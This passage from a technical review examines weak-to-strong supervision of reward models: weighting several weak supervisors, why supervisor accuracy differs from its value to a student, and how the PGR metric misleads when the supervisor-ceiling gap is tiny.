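Another approach is to use several supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain weak supervision often left the strong model worse than its supervisors when the data changed. Le and colleagues' results were less discouraging, though the two studies cover different tasks. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several weak models while it trains the strong one. They report that it worked for preference alignment and for classifying images and text.

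Giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisors can be a mistake. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student picks up. Suppose a student can represent an answer's quality and politeness but not its length. Each feature is either 1 or −1, all three are independent, and the correct score is quality alone. One supervisor adds 0.9 times length to the correct score, and another adds 0.6 times politeness. Their average squared errors are 0.81 and 0.36, so the second is more accurate. But a student trained on the first supervisor will recover the correct score exactly, because it can't represent length, while a student trained on the second will copy the politeness error in full.

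Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't always enough to find the best weights for the student. Some correct labels are needed, and how many depends partly on the number of supervisors and how their students differ, but not on the size of the student's representation. That would make the method practical with a few supervisors. But the proofs cover only linear students trained with squared error, and nobody has tested the results on preference learning.

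### When the supervisor is as accurate as the ceiling

Some of the PGR values in Le and colleagues' study look absurd. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a Qwen student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1537.5 per cent. The supervisor was right on 87.97 per cent of pairs, the student on 89.20 and the strong ceiling on 88.05, so

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{89.20-87.97}{88.05-87.97}=\frac{1.23}{0.08}\approx15.4.$$

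The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the 0.08-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is about one pair. If the ceiling had ranked two fewer pairs correctly on average, the gap would have been about −0.08 points and the same student would have had a PGR of roughly −1,500 per cent. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.48 points for the supervisor and 0.42 for the ceiling, so the results don't show which of the two is better.

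The PGR can also make a small failure look worse than a large one. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen student trained with SEAM scored 3.42 points below its supervisor. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 0.26 points, so the PGR was −1315.4 per cent. On HelpSteer3, the Llama student trained with SEAM scored 15.67 points below its supervisor, but the gap was 5.31 points, so the PGR was −295.1 per cent. When the gap is small, the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor is more informative.

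The gap was below 1 point in four of the 12 combinations of dataset and model family, and the largest gap was 5.31 points. After training on correct labels, Qwen3-1.7B ranked the answers in several of these datasets almost as well as the larger student model did, although it has about a fifth as many parameters and would do worse at most tasks.

Noisy labels can't explain the small gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, although they can hide a difference in judgement. Models agreed with about 88 per cent of the dataset's labels, which would be impossible if much more than 12 per cent were random errors. An error rate of 12 per cent would shrink the gap by only about a quarter ($1-2e=0.76$, where $e$ is the error rate), so the true gap would still be only about 0.1 points.

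The gap between a smaller and a larger model also depends on the test comparisons. Among the Skywork reward models built by Liu and colleagues, the 1.7B Qwen3 model scored 67.6 and the 8B one 70.6 on a benchmark of human preferences. On RewardBench 2, which has harder comparisons, they scored 68.3 and 78.2. Guessing scores about 50 on the first benchmark and 25 on RewardBench 2, so the 8B model's lead grows from about 6 to 13 per cent of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

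Experiments on common preference datasets often provide little evidence about supervising a more capable system, because the "weak" supervisor is hardly weak at the task. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models with a wide gap in ability, and also tested them on outside benchmarks.

A more relevant experiment would use pairs that are hard for the supervisor but not for the student. No 2026 study appears to have done this with preferences. Lang and colleagues came closest by identifying questions the student could answer without its supervisor, but those questions had known answers. Errors on pairs the supervisor finds hard are also the hardest for it to catch. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that conflicting training goals can make a student err where its supervisor lacks knowledge.

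Researchers could find suitable pairs by training several small and several large models on correct labels, then keeping the pairs that most of the small models get wrong and most of the large ones get right. They would need a new supervisor and student for the experiment. If they chose pairs that one supervisor got wrong and tested that supervisor's student on them, the supervisor would score zero by construction, and any student that didn't copy it perfectly would seem to have improved.
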